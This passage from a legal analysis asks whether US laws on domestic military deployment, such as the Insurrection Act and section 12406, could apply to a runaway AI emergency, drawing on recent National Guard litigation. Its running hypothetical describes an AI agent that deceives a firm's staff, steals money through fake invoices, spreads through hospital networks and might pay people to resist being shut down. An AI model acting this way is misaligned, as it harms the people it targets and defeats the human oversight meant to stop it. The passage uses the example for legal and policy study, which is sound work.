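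State law can also limit use of the Guard. In *District of Columbia v. Donald J. Trump* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed that governors can often call out the Guard only in particular situations. A statute written for riots and floods may not clearly cover an AI agent inside a billing system.

### The Washington deployment

That ruling came from a lawsuit over the largest recent test of this route. On 11 August 2025, President Trump ordered the District of Columbia's Guard to help fight crime in Washington and told the Secretary of Defense to seek more troops from state governors. More than 2,000 Guard members, including units from nine states, were soon patrolling places such as Metro stations, parks and shopping streets, all under Title 32. The city sued on 4 September.

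Judge Jia Cobb ruled for the city on 20 November. She held that the president could call out the District's Guard for a crime-deterrence mission only when local law allowed it. The relevant provision requires an actual or threatened riot, mob or "body of men acting together by force", as well as a request from the mayor, the US marshal or the National Capital Service Director. She pointed to earlier emergencies, including the riots of 1968 and the protests of 2020, in which such officials had first requested the Guard. She also held that section 502 didn't authorise the request for troops from other states.

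On her reading, an AI agent attacking the city's networks might not justify calling out the District's Guard even if the mayor asked for help, because software isn't a body of men and the attack isn't a riot. The president could still federalise the Guard if a Title 10 statute allowed it, but the Posse Comitatus Act would then apply.

A three-judge appeals panel suspended her order on 17 December. It thought the government would probably win, largely because the federal government created the District and the District's Guard answers to the president. The panel found it implausible that Congress would let the president's subordinates trigger a deployment that the president couldn't order alone. The city argued that section 502(f), which is in a chapter on training, gave only a minor power related to drills. The panel replied that Congress had limited the next clause to "training" missions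 but left that word out of this one.

The textual argument about training is strong, but the argument about subordinates is weaker because Congress might want an official's request on record even when the president can order that official to make it. In any case, the panel said its decision did not bind the judges who would hear the full appeal.

Neither court decided whether the troops were enforcing the law in violation of the Posse Comitatus Act, or whether federal officials were improperly commanding the state units. The second question is difficult because the agreements that brought those units to Washington left each one under its own state's command but gave "tactical control" to the District's Guard, and so indirectly to the president. If tactical control amounts to presidential command, the units may be only formally outside the Act.

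By October 2026, the National Guard force in Washington had peaked at about 5,000, and the government had extended the mission to January 2029, according to ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital* (2026). At the appeals court hearing on 14 October, a new panel asked whether a president's power to use the Guard in Washington had any limit. Eric McArthur, representing the government, answered that the president had to be calling it out to aid the civil authorities. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked how the deployment avoided being a federalisation that would conflict with the Posse Comitatus Act, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026).

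Mitchell Reich, representing the city, accepted that the president could send in the Guard to suppress any organised violence, but argued that this deployment illegally used the military for policing. The judges pressed him on what requiring a request would achieve. Pillard noted that the president controls two of the three people who can make one, and called the requirement "not much of a speedbump", though still a speedbump, according to Talking Points Memo's *Over a Year into Occupation, DC Fights to Get Armed National Guard* (2026).

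The court was still considering the case on 5 November, according to *Brooke Pinto calls on 5 incoming governors to withdraw 628 National Guard* (Blair, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December. Pinto, a member of the city's council, was asking newly elected governors in five states to bring 628 troops home. The governors could do so without waiting for a ruling because those troops serve under Title 32.

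## Could a president invoke the Insurrection Act over an AI incident?

A president who wanted soldiers to do more police work in an AI emergency than the support statutes allow would probably turn to the Insurrection Act. The act has five short sections, and whether it covers an AI incident depends on a few words that Congress never defined.

### What the Act says

Sections 251 to 253 contain four triggers. Most of the wording in the U.S. Code's *Insurrection* (2023) goes back to the 19th century.

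| Section | What must be happening | Who must ask | What the president may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | "an insurrection in any State against its government" | The state's legislature, or its governor if the legislature can't be convened | Use the armed forces, and the militia of other states, to suppress the insurrection |
| 252 | "unlawful obstructions, combinations, or assemblages", or a rebellion against federal authority, make it "impracticable" to enforce federal law in a state "by the ordinary course of judicial proceedings" | Nobody | Use the armed forces, and any state's militia, to enforce those laws or suppress the rebellion |
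| 253(1) | An "insurrection, domestic violence, unlawful combination, or conspiracy" hinders state and federal law so badly that a group of people loses a constitutional right, and the state can't or won't protect it | Nobody | Take "such measures as he considers necessary", with the militia, the armed forces or "any other means" |
| 253(2) | One of the same four things "opposes or obstructs the execution" of federal law, or "impedes the course of justice" under it | Nobody | The same as under 253(1) |

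"Domestic violence" here has its older meaning of violence inside a state, such as a riot. Sections 251 and 252 provide that the president "may" act, while section 253 uses "shall".

Under section 254, a president who decides to use troops must immediately issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to "disperse and retire peaceably to their abodes within a limited time". President Eisenhower's 1957 proclamation addressed everyone in Arkansas obstructing court orders on school enrolment in Little Rock. President Kennedy's June 1963 proclamation named the governor of Alabama. Section 255 counts Guam and the Virgin Islands as states.

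The militia today mostly means the National Guard, but under federal law it also includes most able-bodied men from 17 to 44. CNAS (2025) noted that the Supreme Court once thought a president might be able to call these men up under the Act but left the question open. A president short of cyber specialists might therefore try to draft civilian engineers.

### The record since 1792

In *An Army Turned Inward*, Goitein and Nunn (2023) count 40 proclamations covering 30 separate crises. The earliest was the Whiskey Rebellion of 1794, a revolt in Pennsylvania against a federal tax on liquor. At the time, a federal judge had to certify that troops were needed to enforce the law, but Congress removed that requirement in 1795.

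Lincoln's invocation of the Insurrection Act at the start of the Civil War lasted more than five years, longer than any other. Grant used the Act against the Ku Klux Klan in the 1870s. Later presidents sent troops into labour disputes, nearly always on the employers' side, and Cleveland twice used troops to protect Chinese immigrants from mobs in Washington Territory. Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson invoked the Act to enforce desegregation orders and protect civil rights marchers. Since 1965, presidents have invoked it only for riots and other civil disturbances. In a few cases, the threat of troops was enough and the president sent none.

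A president last invoked the Act in 1992, when California's governor asked for help with riots in Los Angeles after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King. The gap since then is the longest in the Act's history.

President Trump came close to invoking the Insurrection Act in January 2026, when he threatened to send troops against protesters in Minnesota. The next day he told reporters that he didn't think he needed the Act. The Pentagon still told 1,500 soldiers in Alaska to be ready, according to Reason's *The Insurrection Act, Which Trump Keeps Threatening To Invoke, Is Alarmingly Vague* (2026). Military planners had already raised the question of invoking the Act in a February 2025 wargame on border control, according to a slide published in *NORTHCOM CONPLAN 3900* (Eddington, 2026). Eddington was still writing about invocation as a prospect in August 2026, as was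 Braver (2026) on 9 November in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History*. No invocation had come to light by early December.

No president has ever invoked the Act over a computer attack. The 30 crises in which presidents have invoked it all involved people whom troops could face in the street or on a battlefield.

### What an invocation changes

Invoking the Insurrection Act allows soldiers to enforce the law, including by making arrests and carrying out searches alongside the marshals and the FBI. The Act doesn't create new crimes or transfer anyone's property to the government. States United's *Sharing the Facts About the Insurrection Act* points out that deployed troops remain bound by all other laws.

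In the example case, soldiers acting under a valid invocation could serve a search warrant at the data centre. Without a warrant, they would need the same emergency justification as FBI agents. If no law allowed civilian officials to switch off the other customers' machines, invoking the Act wouldn't normally allow soldiers to do it either. The president also couldn't put the military in charge of the surrounding city. Goitein and Nunn read the Act as letting troops assist civilian authorities but not replace them, and Hodge and Ghaith, in *Exploring Constitutional Limits of Insurrection Powers*, agree that it doesn't directly authorise martial law.

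A president's lawyers could object that section 253 allows "any other means" and whatever measures the president considers necessary, which they could say include cutting the power to a data centre. Goitein and Nunn concede that the wording doesn't limit what the president may do, but they argue that every action must still comply with the Constitution and that courts shouldn't read such broad language as permission to break other statutes. Their reading is safer, because otherwise a clause written to defeat the Klan would let a president override almost any property or privacy law during a disturbance. But the lawyers' objection has some basis in the text, which is one reason a president might choose section 253 over section 252.

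### The dispute over the obstruction clause

Section 253(2) would be the easiest part of the Insurrection Act to stretch to cover an AI incident because, read literally, it applies to any conspiracy that obstructs federal law. Goitein and Nunn give the example of two people plotting to intimidate a witness in a federal trial. If even a failed attempt counts as opposing the law, the president could in theory deploy the 82nd Airborne Division against them. Reason concludes that the Act arguably permits deployment in nearly any kind of domestic disorder, which would leave few of the Posse Comitatus Act's limits in place.

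The argument for reading the obstruction clause more narrowly starts with its history. In the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871, that clause and the clause on constitutional rights were parts of one long sentence. Congress split them into two numbered paragraphs when it recodified the law in 1956. Goitein and Nunn think the split changed the meaning, and they found almost no record of whether Congress intended that.

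The obstruction clause in the 1871 sentence referred to "any such" insurrection or conspiracy. "Such" could refer to the kind of violence just described, in which people lost their constitutional rights and the state failed to protect them. It could also refer only to the list of four disturbances, in which case obstruction was a separate trigger from the beginning. The second reading has the advantage of giving the obstruction clause an effect of its own.

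Braver and Desai (2026), in *Why the Insurrection Act’s Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, also rely on the drafting history, which they think places substantial limits on presidential authority. Dickinson (2024), in *How the Insurrection Act (Properly Understood) Limits Domestic Deployments*, describes a 1964 memo in which the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch, reached a narrow reading on different grounds. Congress passed the 1871 law to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment, which restrains states, not private individuals. The office therefore concluded that a president acting without a state's request needs either a court order that state or local officials refuse to enforce or a serious and general breakdown of state and local authority.

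Fishman (2025), in *Don't Fear the Insurrection Act*, makes the fullest case for broad presidential power. He wants troops to help with deportations, but much of his argument would apply to any president. He points out that opponents of the 1871 law predicted a despotism that never came, and that presidents instead used the Act to protect freed slaves, immigrants and Black schoolchildren when local officials wouldn't. He also cites Supreme Court language that the national government may clear away obstructions to interstate commerce and the mails, with the army if necessary. An AI agent that stopped payments to hospitals across the country would obstruct commerce at least as much as a rail strike.

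The Supreme Court's 1827 decision in *Martin v. Mott* also helps Fishman, because it treated the president as the only judge of whether an emergency existed. Later decisions relied on it to defer completely to the president, according to Executive Functions' *Martin v. Mott Enters the Stage*, although scholars now dispute how far the ruling reaches.

There is also a practical argument for broad power. The Congress of 1871 chose sweeping words because two narrower laws had failed to stop the Klan. A statute with a precise list of dangers would not cover one its drafters hadn't imagined, such as a runaway AI system. But the record of restraint that Fishman praises is due in good part to government lawyers who read the Act narrowly. A president who adopted the literal reading would remove one of the reasons the law has caused so little harm.

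The current text favours the broad view, but the history gives real support to the narrow one, so officials planning for an AI emergency can't safely assume that either will prevail.

### A governor asks for help after a blackout

Suppose an AI system brings down a state's power grid, looting breaks out after several nights, and the governor asks Washington for troops. Section 251 is the obvious choice, although looters usually want goods and aren't trying to overthrow the state government. Presidents haven't insisted on that distinction. According to Dickinson, they have used section 251 for labour disputes, racial unrest and looting after disasters when states asked. The legislature is supposed to make the request unless it can't meet, which would be easier to show during a statewide blackout.

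Troops could then patrol the streets and arrest looters. Their authority under section 251 would come from the unrest, so it wouldn't extend to the AI system that caused the blackout or let soldiers guarding shops enter a data centre across the city. If the population stayed calm, there would be no insurrection to suppress, and the governor would be asking for disaster relief. Congress added disasters to the Act in 2006 but removed them in 2008, which makes it hard to argue that a disaster alone is enough.

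Even a deployment that everyone wants can go wrong. In Los Angeles in 1992, Marines went with police officers to a house where someone had reported a domestic dispute. Someone fired birdshot at the officers, and one of them shouted "Cover me". He wanted the Marines to stand guard and be ready to help, but they fired many rounds into the house.

### A company defies a court order

If a federal judge ordered a company to shut down an AI system and the company left it running, Section 252 would be the closest fit. Joshua Braver, a law professor quoted in Reason's *The Case Against Deferring to Presidential Invocations of the Insurrection Act* (2026), argues that this section presupposes a real court process, such as an injunction or a warrant. The judge's order would meet that condition. But Braver adds that enforcing the law through that process must also be impracticable, so resistance alone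 isn't enough.

Courts could enforce an order against most companies without troops. The judge could impose daily fines, jail executives for contempt and send marshals to the building. The history of this section of the Act also suggests that it assumes physical resistance. The 1861 version applied where people might "forcibly" oppose federal law, and the revisers of 1956 dropped that wording only because they considered it redundant. A company that files appeals and ignores deadlines isn't using force.

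In the desegregation cases, presidents sent troops to enforce federal court orders that state officials or violent crowds were obstructing, so those cases are weaker precedents for an AI incident without such obstruction. Under the 1964 memo, a lesser breakdown of state authority is enough when there is a federal court order, but the memo's standard still involves state or local officials refusing to carry out the order. If a governor sent state police to keep marshals out of a data centre, this would resemble Little Rock. Armed private guards turning the marshals away would also bring the case much closer to section 252.

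The government's best argument would be that the courts are too slow. Contempt proceedings can take days, while the agent in the example case might reach another hospital every few hours. A remedy that would come too late could reasonably count as "impracticable." But marshals can enter a building within hours, and the military could lend them technical advisers without the president invoking the Act. The argument would work only if there were too few marshals, or if the shutdown needed skills that advisers couldn't teach them in time.

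Under section 253(2), a president could call the executives' agreement to defy the judge a conspiracy that impedes the course of justice. This argument works under the literal reading, but it would probably fail under the 1964 memo's reading as long as local police were willing to help. If the order came from a state court and rested only on state law, neither section 252 nor section 253(2) would apply, because both concern federal law.

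### People run the harmful system on purpose

The Act applies more easily if people deliberately use the agent. Two or more people who agree to break into hospital networks have formed a conspiracy in the ordinary criminal sense, and their break-ins violate federal law.

That may still not be enough, because breaking a law is different from obstructing its execution. A bank robber breaks federal law but obstructs its execution only by interfering with the people who enforce it. If every agreement to commit a federal crime met section 253(2), presidents could use the army against ordinary drug dealers and tax cheats, and Congress would have had little need to list the kinds of military help allowed in drug cases. A gang that used its AI agent to steal money would be committing crimes, but it would also be obstructing the law if it used the agent to wipe FBI evidence or shut down a federal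 court's computers.

Section 253(1) would cover fewer attacks than it seems to. Patients who lose access to a hospital suffer serious harm, but the Constitution mostly protects people against governments and doesn't guarantee them hospital care. The text would fit fairly well if a group used an AI system to stop one community from voting in a federal election and the state couldn't restore its systems in time. Under the 1964 memo, the state would have to be involved in the violation or helpless to prevent it. A state with a few overworked security staff might be helpless against such an attack.

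Conspiracies and combinations normally need at least two people, but one person running a hundred copies of an agent could do as much damage as a large gang. The copies probably don't count as conspirators, because the law doesn't treat software as a person who can agree to commit a crime. The president would therefore have to argue that the attack was itself "domestic violence" or an "unlawful obstruction". Those terms are also the most promising when no human is involved.

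### The system has no human behind it

No court decision or published government opinion settles whether the Act can apply to a system like the one in the example case. Croner (2026) argues in *Presidential Discretion and the Insurrection Act* that courts, not the president, should decide what the Act's terms mean. He points to a ruling in the Chicago Guard case that gave the president no deference on the meaning of "rebellion".

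"Insurrection" is the weakest ground for invoking the Act over an AI incident. It means people rising against a government, and section 251 specifically requires an insurrection against the state's government. An agent that steals money through fake invoices isn't challenging anyone's authority to govern. An AI system that seized control of a state's emergency communications and issued its own orders would come closer to insurrection, but a judge would still have to accept that something with no allegiance to a government can rebel against it.

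"Conspiracy" requires an agreement between people with a shared criminal purpose. The agent deceived the firm's staff, so they made no such agreement. Several copies of the agent might exchange messages and divide up the work, but no prosecutor could charge the copies.

"Combination" is vaguer. *Reason* reported that a group convened by the American Law Institute listed it in 2024 among the Act's antiquated terms. Coordinated software is a combination in the everyday sense, and the word doesn't carry the same requirement of a guilty agreement. But the next section of the Ku Klux Klan Act dealt with combinations that had become "organized and armed, and so numerous and powerful" that they could overthrow state authority by violence. The lawmakers were plainly thinking of bands of men, even if section 253 also covers smaller and less organised groups.

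"Domestic violence" is more promising for the government because it describes an event rather than a group. If an agent opened the valves at a chemical plant and killed the people nearby, many would call that violence. But the other terms in the list count against this reading, because they all describe people acting together, and judges often interpret a word in a list by the words around it. A flood can kill just as many people, but Congress has dealt with floods in disaster law. The thefts and computer failures in the example case would be even harder to describe as violence.

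A president might do better with "unlawful obstructions" in section 252. Judges can't jail an AI agent or hold it in contempt, so a president could argue with some force that the ordinary course of judicial proceedings can never work against it. But judges can issue warrants for the servers and orders to the firm, the data centre and the network providers. If they obey, the courts are working normally. The case for section 252 would be much stronger if the agent had disabled the courts too, because Braver makes an exception for a judiciary that has collapsed.

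The proclamation requirement shows how poorly the Act fits an AI incident. The president must order insurgents to return to their homes, which an AI agent can't do. The president could address the order to anyone controlling the agent, and a mistaken guess about who they were might not invalidate the deployment. But the requirement presupposes human insurgents, and an AI incident may not involve any.

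The Act probably doesn't cover an AI system acting entirely alone, but few incidents would stay that way for long. The agent in the example case has money and could hire people to move equipment or keep marshals out of a building. Two people who knowingly helped it resist a shutdown could be a conspiracy even if neither knew they were working for software. Officials might also suspect human control for days before they could rule it out, as the responders at Hugging Face had to do. A president could invoke the Act in good faith during those days and later learn there had been no insurgents.

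### The comparison with public health emergencies

An epidemic raises a similar problem, because a virus can do enormous damage without intent. Hodge and Ghaith, who approach the Act from public health law and emergency medicine, accept that presidents have used troops effectively against clear threats to health and safety. They worry about unrest among people, especially unrest the government has provoked. They argue that using the Act against the immigration protests of 2025 and 2026 would be largely unprecedented and unlawful, because federal agents' conduct was a main cause of the disorder.

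The same objection could arise after an AI incident. If officials cut a city's internet access to contain an AI agent, residents rioted, and the president sent troops, the government would be using the military to control a reaction to its own measures. Residents would keep their right to protest peacefully, even if protests made the shutdown harder to maintain.

In an epidemic, troops deployed under the Act could stop a violent crowd from driving federal health officers out of a quarantine station. They would be enforcing quarantine powers that civilian officials already had. A separate law, 42 U.S.C. 97, which is another exception on Goitein and Nunn's list, requires commanders of coastal forts to help enforce state quarantines on ships.

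Officials facing a rogue AI system have no shutdown power as well established as the power to quarantine. The bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous systems shut down would create one. Until Congress passes that bill or a similar one, a president who invoked the Insurrection Act might have enough troops but still need a judge to identify a law for them to enforce.

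## Would the courts stop an unlawful deployment, and how fast?

Section 12406 of Title 10 lets a president take command of a state's National Guard without invoking the Insurrection Act. President Trump relied on it for deployments to Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago in 2025. The lawsuits over those deployments are the best available evidence of how judges would handle a disputed deployment in an AI emergency.

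### Section 12406 and the Supreme Court

Section 12406 lets the president call up as many Guard members as he considers necessary if a foreign nation has invaded or threatens to invade, if there is a rebellion or a danger of one against the federal government, or if he "is unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The orders go through the state's governor.

The third condition looks the most useful in an AI emergency. Many Guard cyber specialists work in technology as civilians, and a president might want them even if their governor refused to send them.

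In *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused on 23 December 2025 to lift a block on deploying the National Guard in Illinois. Trump had called up 300 Illinois Guard members on 4 October to protect federal personnel and property, mainly around Chicago, where some protesters had attacked immigration officers. A trial judge blocked both the call-up and the deployment. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, then allowed the call-up but kept the block on deployment.

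Five justices supported the unsigned opinion, according to Law Dork's *Supreme Court, on a 6-3 vote, rejects Trump's effort*, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed only with the result. The majority concluded that "regular forces" likely means the regular military, rejecting the government's argument that it meant civilian officers such as immigration agents. On the majority's reading, a president must be unable to execute the laws with the military, and that condition likely applies only where the military could legally execute them. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the military to do so, so a president probably needs some other authority to use regular troops for law enforcement before he can call up the Guard under this condition.

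The government hadn't cited a statute giving such authority. It relied instead on the protective power, the president's claimed constitutional power to use troops to protect federal personnel, property and functions. But government lawyers have long argued that such protection isn't "executing the laws" under the Posse Comitatus Act. If that's right, the majority reasoned, it's hard to see how protection could count as executing the laws under section 12406.

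Croner considers the third condition essentially unusable after this ruling. In the example case, a president couldn't use the condition to take over a governor's cyber unit to search servers without invoking the Insurrection Act. If he had validly invoked section 252 or 253, he wouldn't need the condition, because those sections already let him call up the militia. Other statutes let a president mobilise Guard members as reservists in a declared national emergency, but they don't authorise anyone to execute the laws.

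Kavanaugh would have ruled more narrowly, on the ground that Trump hadn't determined that the military, as distinct from civilian officers, was unable to do the job. A president could meet that objection by adding a sentence to the order. Kavanaugh worried about a mob threatening to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia when regular troops couldn't arrive in time. Under the majority's reading, he wrote, the president presumably couldn't use this condition to federalise nearby Guard units. He also predicted that this reading might lead presidents to use regular troops more often.

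Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that Illinois had originally accepted the government's reading of "regular forces". Just Security recounted that the issue reached the justices through a brief by Marty Lederman, a law professor who represented neither side. Alito also argued that people can be "unable" to do something for legal reasons, like a driver with a suspended licence. Although that is an ordinary use of the word, here it would mean the condition hardly limited anything. The law nearly always bars regular troops from policing, so nearly every president could claim to be unable to use them.

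Alito also doubted that the Posse Comitatus Act covers federalised Guard members at all, because the Act lists the Army and other services but not the Guard. If he were right, the Act would not cover a Guard cyber specialist even under presidential command. However, Title 10 defines the Army as including the Army National Guard while it is in federal service, and the Act covers "any part" of the Army.

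Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented separately and would have let the deployment proceed based on the narrow arguments the parties had preserved. He left for another case what he called the even graver question of when, if ever, the Constitution allows the professional military to enforce the law at home.

The majority ruled only on what was likely, at a preliminary stage, and expressly left open whether courts may review a president's findings under "any other statute", which includes the Insurrection Act. Even so, Kavanaugh expected lower courts to treat the decision as binding when someone seeks a temporary injunction in similar circumstances. That would save time in the next case.

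### The Ninth Circuit on rebellion

In Los Angeles the government claimed both a rebellion and an inability to execute the laws. On 12 June 2025 Breyer rejected both claims. He wrote that the protests "fall far short of rebellion", as OPB (2025) reported. Under his definition, a rebellion must be armed, organised, open, and directed against the government as a whole. A week later a Ninth Circuit panel suspended his order. It found that Trump had probably acted lawfully under the third condition, inability to execute the laws, and did not decide whether there was a rebellion.

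*Trump v. Illinois* undercut that reasoning, and on 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled the other way. A split panel upheld the injunction and found that the deployment violated the separation of powers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*. The claim of rebellion wasn't even "a colorable assessment" of the situation, according to a quotation in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), a story based on a release from the governor's office. The release also overstated the Supreme Court's Illinois decision by describing it as a holding that the call-up was illegal.

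Somin welcomed the panel's narrow definition of rebellion but noted that the ruling had little immediate effect because the deployment had ended months earlier. Under the ordinary deadlines, the government has until 7 December to ask for a rehearing and until late January to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

The agent in the example case works in secret, so it fits a definition of rebellion like Breyer's as poorly as it fits "insurrection". To call up the Guard for a rebellion, a president would need evidence that people behind the agent were openly fighting the government.

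### How far judges would defer

The government relies mainly on *Martin v. Mott* (1827) to argue that these decisions should be left to the president. Jacob Mott, a militiaman, ignored a call to serve in the War of 1812. A court-martial fined him, and a deputy marshal seized his mare to cover the fine. Mott sued, and Justice Joseph Story wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the authority to decide whether an emergency had arisen "belongs exclusively to the President".

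Croner reads *Mott* more narrowly. Story was worried about soldiers deciding for themselves whether to obey during a foreign invasion, and he did not have to decide whether courts could review a deployment at home. In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), the Supreme Court relied on *Mott* in a dispute over two rival governments in Rhode Island, but Croner points out that the president never called out the militia there. The Seventh Circuit made a similar distinction in the Chicago case, where judges were reviewing the president's decision and no militiaman was refusing to serve.

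Since June 2025, the Ninth Circuit has taken a middle position, reviewing the president's decision only to check that he made a colorable assessment of the facts and law within a "range of honest judgment". It applied that test in the Portland case and traced the phrase to *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) (Ninth Circuit, 2025).

*Sterling* may be a better guide to an AI emergency than the riot cases, because it involved troops controlling what businesses did with their own equipment, much as they would if they closed a data centre. In 1931 the governor of Texas declared martial law and sent the state's Guard to limit production in the East Texas oil fields. Some well owners sued, and the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the governor. It agreed that a governor needs room for honest judgment in an emergency, but held that judges decide whether he has overstepped the limits.

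Law & Crime reported in 2025 that Judge Ronald Gould thought the Ninth Circuit's test gave the president "an almost unfettered ability" to send troops into cities. He struggled to think of a likely situation in which the government would lose under it. The government did lose under it in the October 2026 ruling, but Gould still had reason to worry, because the same test had allowed the deployment to continue through the summer and autumn of 2025.

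Braver agrees with the October result but thinks the court was still too deferential. The judges cited the history of the deployment statutes to support their deference, but he argues that this history weighs against it. He is more concerned that courts will apply the same deference to the Insurrection Act. Another Ninth Circuit judge (2025) had already urged colleagues in the Portland case to rethink the test in light of the Constitution's Domestic Violence Clause. That clause promises states federal protection against domestic violence when they ask for it, which makes deference harder to justify when a state objects.

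Not all of the history supports Braver's argument. *Mott* interpreted the 1795 law, in which Congress had dropped the requirement for a judge's certificate. Section 252 also applies whenever the president "considers" that obstructions make it impracticable to enforce the law through the courts. The conditions in section 12406 include no such wording, and the Ninth Circuit relied on that kind of omission when it held that Congress hadn't made the president the sole judge of whether they were met. The government would therefore have a better argument in defending the use of section 252 than the one that failed in California. Section 253 is less helpful to the government because it leaves the measures to the president's judgment without clearly doing the same for the conditions.

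Courts also have practical reasons to defer. Alito argued that only the president and his subordinates can weigh a domestic deployment against all the military's other needs. In an AI emergency, they might also have classified information about how an agent spreads, while a judge would be reading a hastily written declaration that was already out of date. If the judge wrongly stopped the response, hospitals could lose their computer systems that night.

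But these reasons support deference about facts much more than about law. The Seventh Circuit gave the president considerable deference on what was happening in Chicago and none on what the statute meant. In a riot case, lawyers mostly argue about how bad the violence is. In the example case, they might agree on nearly every fact about the agent and argue over whether software can form a "combination". Under the Seventh Circuit's approach, deference would do little to help a president on that question. The Ninth Circuit's test mentions both facts and law, so deference might help more in California, where many AI companies have their headquarters.

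### What a court could do about a breach

The Posse Comitatus Act provides for criminal prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, and it answers to the president who ordered the deployment. After *Trump v. United States* (2024), a president has absolute immunity for using his core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Subordinates don't share that immunity, but the president can pardon them. A later administration would usually have five years to bring charges and would have to prove that the officials acted wilfully.

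An injunction is more useful because it can stop troops while they are still deployed. The Posse Comitatus Act doesn't provide for private lawsuits, so the government can object that nobody may enforce it through a civil case. Judge Breyer issued an injunction anyway in September 2025. Some plaintiffs could avoid the dispute by arguing, as California did against the call-up, that the president had exceeded a different statute or violated the Constitution.

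Defendants can ask a court to exclude evidence that soldiers gathered unlawfully, but courts rarely agree. In *Dreyer*, the Ninth Circuit let prosecutors use what the naval investigator had found because it wasn't convinced that exclusion was needed to deter future violations. The example case might have no human defendant, and then there would be no trial from which to exclude evidence.

Suing for damages has become harder. The Wounded Knee residents' suit in *Bissonette* survived a motion to dismiss in 1985, but *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) made it very difficult to bring new kinds of constitutional claims for damages against federal officers. Qualified immunity also protects officers unless they violated a clearly established right, and no court has decided how soldiers must behave when responding to a rogue AI agent.

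A plaintiff also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court can remedy. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people sued over the Army's surveillance of civilian political activity, saying that it discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit 5–4 because the plaintiffs hadn't shown a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. If soldiers seized a data centre, its owner would have standing, but a customer who merely suspected that the soldiers had copied files there probably wouldn't.

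States could lose standing to sue too. California had an obvious injury in 2025 because Trump had taken command of its Guard. If a president used Cyber Command's regular teams instead, as Kavanaugh's prediction would suggest, a governor would lose no troops and would need to show some other harm.

### From order to ruling in Los Angeles

The first rulings in the Los Angeles litigation came within days, but the rest of the litigation took far longer. California sued two days after the first deployment order, according to Reason (2025), and got a ruling three days later. JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit blocks removal of California National Guard from federal control* reports that the appeals court blocked that ruling the same day.

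| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2025 | Trump orders the first 2,000 Guard members into federal service | 0 |
| 9 June | California sues | 2 |
| 12 June | Breyer rules the call-up illegal, and the Ninth Circuit blocks his order within hours | 5 |
| 17 June | The appeals panel hears arguments | 10 |
| 19 June | The panel lets the deployment continue | 12 |
| 2 September | Breyer rules that the troops broke the Posse Comitatus Act | 87 |
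| 22 October | The Ninth Circuit declines to rehear the June decision | 137 |
| 10 December | Breyer orders the Guard returned to the governor | 186 |
| 23 December | The Supreme Court rules in the Illinois case, and the Los Angeles deployment ends soon afterwards | 199 |
| 23 October 2026 | The Ninth Circuit holds the call-up likely illegal | 503 |

Trump's call-up covered 60 days, according to the Ninth Circuit (2025). More than 120 days had passed when that court refused to reconsider its decision against Breyer. The Supreme Court ruled 80 days after the Illinois call-up. Many legal experts had expected that emergency decision within days or weeks, GBH (2025) reported.

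The courts also acted in time in the Illinois case. Within 12 days of the call-up, a trial judge had blocked the deployment and the Seventh Circuit had kept the block in place. California won its first ruling about as quickly as Illinois did, so the main difference was whether the appeals court left the trial judge's order in force while it considered the case.

Twelve days is still slow for an AI emergency. OpenAI took about that long in July 2026 to connect its own models to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agent in the example case could reach dozens more organisations in that time.

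Judges can move faster when lives or liberty are at stake. On 15 March 2025, the day *J.G.G. v. Trump* was filed, a federal judge in Washington ordered the government to turn back planes carrying deported Venezuelans. The planes flew on to El Salvador, and the Supreme Court later set the order aside because the detainees had sued in the wrong court. A court can issue an order the same day, but officials may already have finished what it forbids or may go ahead despite it.

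A court's options would therefore depend on how long the military's task took. Soldiers could cut the power to a data centre before anyone had filed a suit, and a judge could then decide only whether they must restore it. If Cyber Command spent three weeks inside hospital networks, a judge would have time to stop or limit the work. A shutdown lasting months would also leave time for an appeal.

### Cyber operations that no plaintiff knows about

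The troops in Los Angeles were in plain sight, so California could sue within two days, and the trial then made the military's training slides and emails public. With a cyber operation, a plaintiff might need internal documents like these before suing, to discover that there was anything to sue over.

A military team could enter a hospital's system through the same stolen account as the AI agent, delete the agent and leave. The hospital's staff might notice only that the attack had stopped. If they suspected the military and sued, *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) would be an obstacle. In that case, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the proof out of court.

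Criminal trials sometimes expose such operations, as in *Dreyer*, because prosecutors must explain where their evidence came from. An incident with no human culprit would not lead to a criminal trial, so disclosure would depend on a company examining its own logs, a congressional committee asking questions, or someone inside the military reporting the operation.

### Orders of doubtful legality

A service member ordered to join such an operation can't wait for a court either. Troops must obey lawful orders, and under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, courts presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. Those who disobey do so at their own risk, as Mott did. The presumption doesn't apply to patently illegal orders, such as orders to commit a crime, and troops must refuse those.

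Breaking the Posse Comitatus Act is a crime, but an order that would break it often isn't patently illegal. An order for soldiers to arrest every engineer at a company without any legal basis would be obviously illegal. But if a Cyber Command operator were ordered to follow an AI agent from an Army hospital's network into a civilian one, lawyers could disagree about whether the military-purpose doctrine allowed it.

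The operator should ask about the mission's purpose and legal authority, raise the concern with the commander and a military lawyer, and keep a record of the answers. If the order still isn't patently illegal, the operator is expected under military law to carry it out. Obedience is generally a defence at a court-martial unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. An operator who refused could be punished unless a military judge later agreed that the order was unlawful.

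## Can troops act on the president's constitutional power alone?

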